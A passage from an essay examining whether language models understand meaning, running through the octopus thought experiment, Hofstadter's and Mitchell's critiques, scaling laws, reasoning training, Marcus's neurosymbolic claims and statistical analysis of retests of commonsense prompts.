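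Bender and Koller had already described relations among expressions as a kind of "deep syntax" and argued that treating them as meaning ignores what language is for, which is conveying intents. They also borrowed an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, that someone who knows no Chinese couldn't learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. This is convincing for coconuts, because knowing every relation between "coconut" and other words wouldn't tell O, the octopus in their thought experiment, which object is the coconut. It is much less convincing for arithmetic, where the relations among numbers are most of what there is to know. Bender and Koller's own definition of meaning allows intents about abstract worlds, and they count arithmetic as one.

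Even for physical things, the missing part may be small. Michael imagines that O has learned from the messages where every color word lies on three scales (light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out) but doesn't know what any of the words refer to. O then follows the cable to the surface and asks A to show him something light, something dark, and so on for the other scales. Now he can use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown him anything lavender. Michael says O learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. Bender agreed in the discussion that a "toehold" in the world, combined with the patterns in language, could in principle take a learner a long way.

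This leaves the strict claim standing, because O did have to leave the water. But the claim has narrowed to saying that text cannot teach the last piece of meaning, which is much less discouraging for anyone building a language model.

Other philosophers ask whether O needs the trip at all. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus argument is most persuasive to people who assume that only a causal or informational link to the world can make a representation *about* something. Alternatively, a representation can be about something because the two share a structure, as a map and a city do. There is some evidence that text gives models such a structure. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), researchers can map the numbers that represent words in a language model onto those that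 represent images in a vision model, accurately enough to find the right visual concept from the word. This match means that text had already taught the language model much of how visible things resemble one another, though a skeptic can fairly reply that the vision model supplies the link to the world.

### Traces of the world in text

Another reply is that what people write depends partly on how the world is, so a good enough learner can infer things about the world from the text. The Java example shows how, because programmers publish their code along with unit tests, short lines stating what a function should return for a given input. A model that has to predict what follows "assertEquals(f(3)," is in effect being asked to run the function.

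Bender and Koller knew about this objection and accepted that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding. Michael replied that the tests are easy to spot from their form, and that a system trained to predict code has to solve them anyway. Michael's argument is stronger, since GPT-3 learned to do many sums even though OpenAI had not specially equipped it to recognize them.

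Guerzhoy compares the octopus to astronomers, who for most of history could not touch or influence the things they studied. They had only moving points of light, which many theories fitted equally well. A preference for simple theories helped them choose, and Kepler did much of his work with observations Tycho Brahe had already collected. The octopus could likewise look for the simplest world that explains the messages.

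The best answer to this is Pearl's point that someone who only observes can mistake a habit of the people writing for a fact about the world. Michael raises this problem against his own Java argument, noting that if programmers tend to test certain kinds of cases, a learner may not be able to tell that tendency from the rules of the language. Published reports of experiments reduce this problem.

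A related reply is about reference alone. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, people today can refer to Aristotle because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to the man. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, uses Kripke's theory to argue that a language model's words can refer too. But Kripke's speakers each intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and Bender and Koller would say that a model intends nothing, so the argument does not settle the matter.

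### Images and human feedback

The simplest reply is that developers stopped building pure language models. They now train the leading chatbots on pictures as well as text. People also rate the chatbots' answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

Bender and Koller had already exempted such systems. They wrote that a model could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that those data reflect what speakers intend. Their examples were photographs and conversations with a record of whether each exchange succeeded. Ratings of a chatbot's answers are similar to such a record. By the 2020 paper's standards, then, how much meaning a current chatbot has learned is an open question that the octopus thought experiment cannot settle.

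Bender has not taken this option. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) reports her March 2025 debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, where she argued that language models are trained only on the form of words and that a chatbot makes sense only because the people reading its output make sense of it. She said that good answers test how closely a system models its training data, so anyone who claims that it understands needs extraordinary evidence, including access to those data. The demand for access is reasonable, because outsiders who can't see the data often can't tell whether a system is doing more than recalling them. But her description of the training fits GPT-3 much better than it fits the chatbots of 2025.

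### Hofstadter tests Google Translate

By 2018 researchers had built translation systems that learned from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated examples, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding.

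Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was sure that translation requires understanding. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), an essay for The Atlantic, he tested the program after Google had switched it to deep learning. Hofstadter had once spent a year translating Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. He wrote that the idea of machines replacing human translators frightened him, and that he hoped to reassure himself it wasn't about to happen.

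Hofstadter's first test was about a couple who own two of everything, from "his car and her car" to a library each. In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, so "sa voiture" can mean either "his car" or "her car." Google Translate wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture," which loses the point of the sentence. Hofstadter then wrote a French version that made the difference explicit, using "sa voiture à elle" for her car and "sa voiture à lui" for his. Google Translate translated this as "his own car and his own car."

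He then turned to a German passage about the University of Vienna after the First World War. It says that female scholars were out of the question, but Google's version says "scientists did not question anyway." Google did worse with a passage from a Chinese memoir. It translated the name of the author's husband, Zhongshu, as "the book" and described him as a graduate student instead of a supervisor of graduate students.

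Hofstadter concluded that Google Translate was familiar only with strings of letters: "It doesn't even know that words stand for things." He added that a computer could in principle have ideas and know what language is for, but that nobody had designed Google Translate to do so. Longreads (2018) recommended the essay under a headline that omitted this qualification and said Google Translate "will never be very good" at translation. Another response that week, *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), agreed that the program usually fell short of good human translators but said Hofstadter was badly wrong about AI in places.

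The essay accurately described Google Translate in January 2018. Language models now handle sentences like these well. They add "à lui" and "à elle" when a sentence contrasts his car with hers, and they make clear that "Wissenschaftlerinnen" are women. Hofstadter's sentences and translations have been online since 2018, so new sentences of the same kind are a fairer test, and models do well on those too. Literary translation is harder to score, and Hofstadter's standard for it was high.

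Hofstadter changed his mind about AI. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3 was clueless, because it gave straight answers to questions such as what the world record was for crossing the English Channel on foot. About a year later he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected AI to eclipse people soon. He had thought that deep thinking required loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself, and he was astonished at what networks that pass signals in only one direction could produce. He still did not like the results, and that same summer he wrote in The Atlantic about his strong dislike of a text that GPT-4 had written as if it were him.

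Hofstadter had said that a program without understanding would translate badly and say foolish things. When programs stopped making these mistakes, he gave up the conclusion he had drawn. His change of mind shows that he had meant his test seriously, but not that language models understand anything.

### Mitchell's barrier of meaning

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former doctoral student of Hofstadter's, made a broader argument in the New York Times in November 2018. Her title, *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, came from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning." Mitchell's *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020) explains the phrase as the belief that people actually understand the situations they encounter, while even the most advanced AI systems do not yet understand in a humanlike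 way.

Mitchell's evidence was a list of errors. Her phone transcribed "the bareheaded man" as "the bear headed man." Google Translate rendered the pen that a pig was put in as "stylo," a pen for writing. Image-recognition programs misclassified the furniture in a living room after researchers pasted a small elephant into the corner. Hackers could also deliberately make programs fail by altering images in ways that people could barely see. She thought the programs all failed for the same reason: they relied on shallow features because they lacked common sense about the world and other people, and they could not form abstract concepts or draw analogies that would let them adapt to something new.

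Her failure claims up to this point were correct. She then made a limit claim, that deeper networks and larger datasets alone were unlikely to overcome the barrier. She thought the field would probably have to take "a step backward" from ever bigger networks and return to the study of intelligence itself.

Developers did the opposite of what Mitchell advised. They built much bigger networks and trained them on much more data, and the resulting models can correctly identify what kind of pen a pig goes into. This counts heavily against her advice but less against her diagnosis, because people still find inputs that make the best models fail in ways no person would. She had also written only that scale was "not likely" to be enough, and she never said how rare such failures would have to become before she would consider the barrier crossed.

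### What outcomes could refute

Hofstadter and Mitchell both treated understanding as visible in performance, so later improvements in performance counted against their claims. Such improvements also counted against Bender and Koller's statement about sums. Their more general prediction, that a system trained only on form will fail some sufficiently sensitive test, can be confirmed but is hard to refute, because a skeptic can always propose another test. To make it refutable, a skeptic would have to name the test in advance, as Bender and Koller did with "three plus five."

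Given how Bender and Koller define meaning, no outcome could refute their claim that form does not determine it. Readers have often missed this. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) describes papers that cite Bender and Koller as though they had found a defect in particular models. One of these papers used the claim to motivate a new technique for training language models, which makes no sense, since the resulting model would still learn from form alone. It is also a mistake to treat a chatbot's good advice about bears as a refutation, because the claim concerns what is possible in principle and has no bearing on whether the advice will be any good.

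## The view that scale brings understanding, and how models improved

Enthusiasts also made claims about what was possible in principle. In October 2019 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, told The New Yorker that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, that would be "the equivalent of understanding." He thought a network would have to learn what words mean to predict text perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller thought text could never teach it that.

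### Thought vectors

Marcus quoted Sutskever in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020), along with an older claim by Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on deep learning. In 2015 Hinton told the Guardian about a plan to encode thoughts as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Networks could already learn a vector for each word, and arithmetic on these vectors gave sensible results. For example, subtracting France from Paris and adding Italy gave Rome. Hinton expected "thought vectors" to do the same for whole thoughts, and to let programs converse naturally and make leaps of logic. "Basically, they'll have common sense," he said.

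This challenged linguists such as Noam Chomsky, who describe sentences as trees of nested phrases. Marcus conceded that a program with no such trees would be "a powerful indictment of linguistics" if it could converse and reason.

In an interview from late 2020, excerpted on downes.ca, Hinton said that AI needed both several conceptual breakthroughs and "a massive increase in scale." By his rough count, the brain has a thousand times as many connections as GPT-3 has weights.

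### Why predicting text might take a model of the world

Gwern Branwen, the blogger who tried Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3, made the fullest case for scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The essay follows a network through its training and measures its error in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a coin toss. Guessing at random takes 8 bits. Learning that "e" is more common than "z" cuts the error to about 5, and learning which words exist cuts it to 3 or 4. Next the network learns which words often occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington." At about 2 bits it can write "Jefferson was President after Washington," though it sometimes gets the order wrong. People guessing the next character manage about 0.7 bits.

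Better spelling and grammar can't fix most of the remaining errors, such as a character who is alive and ten sentences later is dead, or ice cream that melts in a freezer. Each correction saves very little; Branwen estimated that always choosing the right pronoun for someone called Janelle would save less than 0.02 bits per character. But once a network has learned the easy patterns, these are the only savings left, so further training pushes it toward keeping track of what the text describes.

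Sutskever gave a good example of this in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), an interview with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. On the last page of a detective novel, the detective gathers everyone together and says, "The murderer is". Grammar narrows the next word to a name, but a reader has to have followed the plot to predict which one.

A network could memorize examples, as LOOK-UP did with falling objects. Branwen answered that a table of sums is simpler than a method for adding only while there are few sums to store. The web contains far too many, so at some point the method becomes the simpler way to predict them.

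Branwen had not found this argument convincing before GPT-3, and compared it to a magic trick. Computer scientists know several procedures that would solve any problem given a computer bigger than the universe, and text prediction might have been another. Learning logic this way might take more text than exists, or a network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning anything deeper. These doubts were reasonable, because the argument is about what a nearly perfect predictor must have learned and leaves open whether training will ever produce one.

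### Marcus's reply

Marcus answered in The Gradient that prediction is only one part of comprehension, and the main part is interpretation. Shakespeare's audience understood the comparison of a person to a summer's day, although nobody could have predicted it. GPT-2 could predict without interpreting. When Marcus gave it a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, it wrote that the total was five. It correctly predicted that a number would come next, but it had not worked out what had happened.

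The Shakespeare example shows that people can understand without predicting well. That does not affect Sutskever's claim that nobody could predict perfectly without understanding. The trophy example even supports his claim. A network that has learned only that a number comes next must spread probability over many numbers, while one that tracks the count can put nearly all of it on "three." GPT-2 therefore failed at prediction as well as interpretation.

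Marcus's practical point was stronger. GPT-2 had trained on an enormous amount of text and still failed at this, which he took as a clear sign "that it is time to consider investing in different approaches." Whether that was good advice depended on how quickly such failures would become less common as networks grew.

### The scaling law

That same month, OpenAI published measurements that bore on this question. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, and recorded how well each predicted text. They measured this by the loss. If a model gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, which is 0 for a model that was certain and right and grows as *p* shrinks. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces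 of words.) As long as there was enough training data, the average loss closely followed the formula

*L*(*N*) = (*N*₀ / *N*)⁰·⁰⁷⁶,

where *N* is the number of weights and *N*₀ is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³.

For GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the right word. Using ten times as many weights multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶, or 0.84, which lowers it to 1.93 and raises the typical probability to 14.5%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights.

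Data and computation followed similar laws. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and even making it 40 times wider relative to its depth changed the loss only slightly. This was surprising because researchers had spent years inventing new designs.

The curve had to level off somewhere, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law with an explicit floor,

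*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *AC*⁻ᵅ,

where *C* is the model's size, its data or its computation, and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain at unlimited scale. It treats such laws as local fits, since different conditions give different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues even estimated where their own formulas would break down. At around a trillion weights and a trillion tokens, the formula for computation predicted a lower loss than the formula for data allowed. They guessed that a network of that size might have learned everything reliable that text can teach, but said that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way.

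More money reliably improved the loss, as enthusiasts could argue from the straight line on the graph, but with steeply diminishing returns, as skeptics could argue from the small exponent.

### What the loss curve did not show

The formula predicted how much better GPT-3 would be at predicting text, but not what it would be able to do. The loss is an average over every word, and most words are easy, so a network can learn something important while the average barely changes. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability." They compared it to economic growth, which doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

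Tasks with several steps make the curve even harder to interpret. If a task takes ten steps and every one has to be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it will complete the task 60% of the time. Someone who checks only the final answers will think the model has suddenly acquired a new ability.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but it compares a figure in bits with one in nats, units based on the natural logarithm. In nats, the loss fell by a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.7. This correction strengthens Branwen's point, because a smaller drop than the essay claimed separated a model that could write fluent paragraphs from one that could learn new tasks from its prompt. Branwen acknowledged that nobody had predicted this. Asked in the essay's question-and-answer section what future models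 would learn, Branwen replied "I don't know," and knew of no one else who did.

The scaling results also changed the mind of a pseudonymous blogger who had written about GPT-2 in 2019. The blogger's essay argued that the transformer was specially suited to language, and that its success supported Marcus's 2001 argument that networks need the right built-in structure. Reviewing the essay about a year later, the blogger thought it much less likely that the transformer was specially suited to language, because older recurrent networks might have matched GPT-2 with far more data and computation, and transformers had also worked well on images, video and mathematics. The blogger also admitted to having exaggerated how closely the transformer resembled what Marcus had wanted, possibly because the irony was appealing. Scholars had argued for decades about what a machine would need to do things that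 GPT-2 could now do, and the blogger still thought they should check which of those arguments it had disproved.

### From GPT-3 to the systems of 2026

Developers kept increasing scale, but they changed how they divided computation between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using extra computation mostly to make models larger. With ten times the computation, a developer would use about five times the weights and twice the data. In 2022 DeepMind found that models built this way were trained on too little data. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, outperformed its earlier Gopher model, which had 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens.

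Around the same time, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. A model that has only learned to continue web pages may answer a question with more questions, because some web pages are lists of questions. OpenAI had people write good answers for the model to imitate, and then had them rank several of its answers from best to worst. A second network learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the model's weights so that its answers would be ranked higher by that network. As Sutskever explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023, people supply only the ratings that train the second network, and the AI generates the rest of the training data. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger, so size was not all that mattered. The small model did not contain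 more knowledge than the big one, but it was better at giving people what they had asked for.

Another improvement came from letting models write out their reasoning. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that must answer at once can do only a limited calculation. Writing down intermediate steps gives it more computation and lets it refer back to its own results. In 2022 researchers at Google put a few worked solutions in the prompt of a model with 540 billion weights, and its score on school word problems rose from 18% to 57%. The method did not help models much smaller than about 100 billion weights, so it depended on scale. Sutskever told Patel that models were bad at reasoning in several steps only when they could not "think out loud," and he expected special training to improve their reasoning further.

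That training arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a second interview from November 2025, Sutskever described the method's simplest form. The model gets a problem and writes perhaps thousands of steps before giving a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that one score makes every step more or less likely in future. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check an answer or run a program's tests.

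The Chinese company DeepSeek published the clearest demonstration in January 2025. It trained a model that had learned mainly by predicting text on problems with checkable answers, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers also grew much longer during training, because longer reasoning led to better scores. The network stayed the same size throughout, so neither extra weights nor competition questions in the original training text can explain the gain.

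Sutskever saw a weakness in this kind of training. He compared the models to a student who gets very good at competitive programming by practicing for 10,000 hours, but who will probably have a less impressive career than a student who did well after 100 hours. He said companies choose what to train on, often taking inspiration from the benchmarks they want to look good on.

Tools let models do more than write text. The model writes a request, such as a search query or a short program, in a set format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A coding agent repeats this many times as it reads files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

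Long jobs also require memory. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, while later models can take in a million or more. Agents can also continue a job after the earlier text no longer fits, because they save notes to files and look them up later. This is closer to consulting notes than to learning a skill, since the network's weights usually don't change during the job.

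Formal proof checkers are the strictest of the tools. A mathematician or a model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from explicit rules, so it rejects an argument that is persuasive but wrong. The checker can grade a model's proofs during training and guarantee their correctness afterwards, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant.

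### Scale or additions

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, tried to separate the contribution of reasoning from the rest. They used data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task (in the time a skilled person would need) a model can complete half the time. They modeled this length, *h*, as

*h* = γ₁ · *b* · (1 + γ₂ · *r*),

where *b* is the ability of the base model, *r* is the quality of its trained reasoning (0 for models without any), and the two γs are constants. When they fitted an S-shaped curve to each part, growth in base ability began to slow in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared. On their account, the cost of scaling had held back the base models, and reasoning kept progress going.

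The fit used only 15 models, and Ge and colleagues said they were not making a rigorous forecast. They also fitted a single S-curve, on which overall growth began to slow in June 2025. An S-curve levels off at twice the height it has when growth begins to slow, so task length would have levelled off at a few hours. METR's analysis of the same data showed task length doubling every seven months, with no sign of a plateau. Models have since gone well beyond a few hours, so the single S-curve was wrong.

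Their equation is still useful for thinking about the dispute because it multiplies the contributions of scale and the additions. If that is roughly right, the progress can't be split into a share from each, just as a rectangle's area can't be split into a share from its width and a share from its height.

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a direct test of scale alone. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model so far, without training it to reason at length. It solved 37% of the same AIME problems, against 9% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3-mini, a much cheaper model with reasoning training, solved 87%. Scale still helped, but it was no longer the most cost-effective way to improve results in mathematics.

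### Did hybrid systems vindicate the skeptics?

Marcus thinks these developments proved him right. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), he was already calling for systems that combine neural networks with symbols, known as "neurosymbolic" systems. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he pointed to two DeepMind systems that joined networks to formal mathematics. He extended the claim to leading chatbots in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). In April 2026, he called Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code "plainly neurosymbolic" in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. The next month, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in it, and declared "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001."

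Others are skeptical of combining neural networks with symbolic methods. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is known for the "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake," and reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how networks learn.

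Tools clearly help. When xAI tested Grok 4 on a very hard exam, the model scored about 25% without tools and about 39% with them, though the tools included web search as well as code execution. A calculation in Python is also the kind of operation on variables that Marcus said networks lacked. Anyone who claimed in 2020 that a bigger GPT-3 would make such tools unnecessary was wrong about the systems people use.

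The number of lines of code is much weaker evidence. Almost any large program consists of symbolic code, and much of an agent's code handles files, permissions and the display. It matters more which part does the thinking. In early 2023 hobbyists wrapped GPT-4 in a loop with web search, files and memory, and called the result AutoGPT. It mostly repeated steps without making progress. The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 use the same basic loop, and they work largely because developers trained better networks.

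The two DeepMind systems that Marcus cited in 2024 are an even better test. They reached the silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad using a formal proof checker and problems that people had translated by hand. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary prose, without a proof checker. The symbolic part had been useful, but a better-trained network could do without it. Checkers are still valuable for verifying long proofs that people would struggle to check, which is a separate task from finding them.

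Developers have adopted the part of Marcus's four-part 2020 remedy that was easiest to add from outside the network. In today's systems, tools supply the operations on variables, and an agent's notes are a crude version of the running records he wanted. But the general knowledge is mostly in the weights, learned from text, and the network does most of the reasoning in ordinary language.

### Which statements survive

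Marcus's most modest and most defensible claim is that purely scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI and that developers would have to add symbolic tools, which is how he described the argument of his 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in May 2026 (Marcus, 2026). Developers did add symbolic tools, and nobody has shown that pure scaling would have been enough. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, makes the same case against the idea that "scaling is all you need." But "everything I have said since 2001" includes much more than this claim. Following his 2020 advice to look for different approaches would have set developers back, because the approach he wanted to leave behind produced the network at the center of every system he now cites. The 2024 article that praised neurosymbolic AI also opened with the prediction that generative AI "will soon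 flame out," which has not happened.

Hinton's forecast has held up well as a prediction of what AI programs can do. Programs that represent language as vectors, with no built-in grammar trees, now hold natural conversations and solve hard logic problems. He was less accurate about how they would work, since a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token and often has to write out its reasoning in words. His 2020 view that AI needed both breakthroughs and scale fits what happened later better than either side's slogans.

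Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis was that, given a suitable design, people could train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behavior would emerge. This has held up very well if it means putting more computation into a simple network that learns from more and harder tasks, but it falls short if it means only predicting more text with more weights, because training on ratings and checkable answers contributed so much. *The Scaling Hypothesis* supports the broader reading. In 2020 it described a possible transformer 100 times bigger, trained on text, images and video, at the core of an agent that learned thousands of tasks such as coding. A note added in 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." But the essay was wrong to call GPT-3 unlikely to change many organizations' research, much less start an arms race.

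Sutskever's 2019 claim remains untested, because no model predicts text perfectly and none ever will. He has since become more cautious about scale. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been the "age of scaling," and that he did not believe another hundredfold increase would transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. He thought models generalize far worse than people. He said that a fifteen-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, would not make the models' mistakes. Marcus had put the same complaint first on his list in 2018.

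## Were the published failures fixed?

Marcus published the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, so other people could give them to later models word for word. Several people did, and in March 2023 a model got every retested prompt right. How much that shows depends on how Marcus chose the prompts, which of them people retested, and whether the later models had seen the answers.

### The prompts of 2020

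GPT-2's miscount of the trophies was one of many failures reported in The Gradient. When Marcus described four plates with one cookie on each, GPT-2 put the total at 24. When he wrote that he had left his keys at a pub and gone home, it placed the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere." GPT-2 did no better with places, causes or medicine than with counting, though LeCun dismissed the counting errors as a quirk of numbers. Its answers also changed from one run to the next. Given the same facts about a man from Delphi, in Greece, its answer for his language was Greek, then Latin, then "Coptic Arabic." Its accuracy was 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had presented a month earlier.

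Marcus treated GPT-2, which had almost no knowledge built in, as a test of John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate and learns everything from experience. He concluded that the experiment had failed "so far," so he advised investing in different approaches.

GPT-3 came out four months later. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed it that August in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." When a dinner party host's table was wider than the doorway, GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw. It had a lawyer with stained suit pants and a stylish bathing suit wear the bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns "correlations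 between words, and nothing more." They added that a hundred times more input data had helped only a bit, but the text had grown only about fourteenfold, while the number of weights had grown a hundredfold.

These examples came from a set of 157 tests, which Marcus and Davis (2020) published in full as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called the numbers "essentially meaningless." They had designed the prompts to be hard. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded, without keeping a record, every prompt that the game handled sensibly. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3 itself, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests.

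The 45% success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-3 showed common sense. The full list includes some good answers that the magazine article left out. In one prompt, a hotel keeper giving long directions says that anyone who sees a large Masonic lodge is in Gloucester and has gone too far. A daydreaming walker then looks up and sees the lodge. GPT-3 correctly wrote that the walker was in Gloucester and had gone too far.

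### The retests

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave some of these prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*. He started with nine that GPT-2 had failed. The new model counted the trophies and cookies correctly but put the keys in a purse. Then he tried six that the GPT-3 of 2020 had failed. The new model removed the table's legs instead of sawing the door in half, and it treated the grape juice as harmless. It still had the lawyer wear the bathing suit but added that this would not normally be appropriate, so Alexander gave it half a point.

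Davis and Marcus then reran the whole set, not just the failures, and reported the results in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, one of Alexander's readers asked it to keep its answers short, then gave it all fifteen prompts from his post.

| Date | Model | Prompts | Correct | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 9 that GPT-2 had failed | 5 to 7 | Alexander |
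| June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 6 that GPT-3 had failed | 4.5 | Alexander |
| June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 80 from the 2020 set, whether passed or failed | 40 (and 8 flawed) | Davis and Marcus |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Alexander's 15 | 15 | A reader of Alexander's blog |

Alexander credited the improvement to size. But OpenAI had also trained the newer GPT-3 to follow instructions, so his retest could not separate the effect of size from that of the training.

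### Chance and selection

A setting called temperature controls how often a language model picks a word other than the most likely one, so its answer depends partly on luck unless the temperature is 0. Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7, and the results often differed. The magazine printed the answer from the run at 0, in which the dinner host sawed up the door. At 0.7, the host took the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

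Something similar happened with a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. The magazine printed a continuation that digressed into the history of the Cremation Association of North America. At the other setting, the model wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which counted as a success. The table and cigarette prompts were two of the four that Alexander found clearly fixed in 2022, so the old model could already get at least half of those four right.

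Retesting only the failed prompts can make an unchanged model appear to have improved. Suppose a model has a fixed 45% chance of answering each prompt well. Of 80 prompts, about 36 will pass and 44 will fail. If all 80 are run again, about 20 of the failures will pass and about 20 of the passes will fail. Anyone who retests only the failures will count the 20 new passes but miss the 20 new failures. Davis and Marcus rightly made this objection to Alexander's method.

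Their own data may contain an example of the effect. All of their prompts had gone wrong in AI Dungeon, yet 45% of the tests succeeded when Summers-Stay ran them on GPT-3 directly. Nobody would call that two-week progress in AI. (Chance may not explain all of it, because the game may have used a different version or different settings.)

On the same assumption of a fixed 45% chance, the probability of getting at least four of six right is

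15 × 0.45⁴ × 0.55² + 6 × 0.45⁵ × 0.55 + 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.26.

Alexander's second result would therefore happen about a quarter of the time even with no improvement. His first result was stronger evidence of improvement. GPT-2 scored 20.6% on the pilot benchmark, and if the newer model had been no better, it would have got five or more of the nine questions right only about 2% of the time. This figure is rough because the benchmark's questions were different from those nine.

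GPT-4's 15 out of 15 is much harder to attribute to luck. A model with a 45% chance of passing each prompt would pass all 15 with probability 0.45¹⁵, or about six in a million. If some prompts were easier than others but the average was still 45%, the probability would be even lower, because a perfect run is most likely when all the chances are equal. GPT-4 was clearly better at these prompts, but it was not necessarily reliable. A model that failed one such prompt in ten would still pass all 15 about a fifth of the time.

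### Was the improvement in 2022 only five points?

Davis and Marcus called the change from 45% to 50% "only a slight improvement." With samples this size, chance typically moves the difference by about seven percentage points either way, so the true improvement could have been zero or fifteen points.

They also seem to have graded more harshly the second time. In 2020 they did not mark GPT-3 down for repeating parts of the prompt, since that "does not demonstrate a failure of understanding." In 2022, when the model correctly finished a sentence about sitting behind someone short to get a good view in a theater but then repeated the sentence, they marked the answer flawed. They also failed an answer about eating soup in a restaurant without a spoon, though by their own account its only fault was the suggestion to ask for a fork.

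Their comments describe a bigger change than their totals show. The 2022 model gave far fewer ridiculous answers, mostly stayed on the subject and varied much less. Its answer about the bathing suit began almost word for word like the one Alexander got.

Some answers got worse. In one prompt there are six frogs on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but said five in 2022. Each answer came from a single run, so the change could easily have been luck. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) has better evidence that newer models can do worse. It gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same reasoning problems, and GPT-3.5 gave fewer correct answers than the older GPT-3. GPT-4 did better overall, but it also committed more of the fallacies that people commit. Davis and Marcus had warned that developers aim for better averages, and that nothing guarantees a later model will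 still solve everything an earlier one could.

### Prompts that read like stories

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages, and many of the prompts look like the beginning of a story. In the grape juice prompt, someone is absentminded, has a bad cold and can't smell anything. A writer would normally include those details only if something were wrong with the drink.

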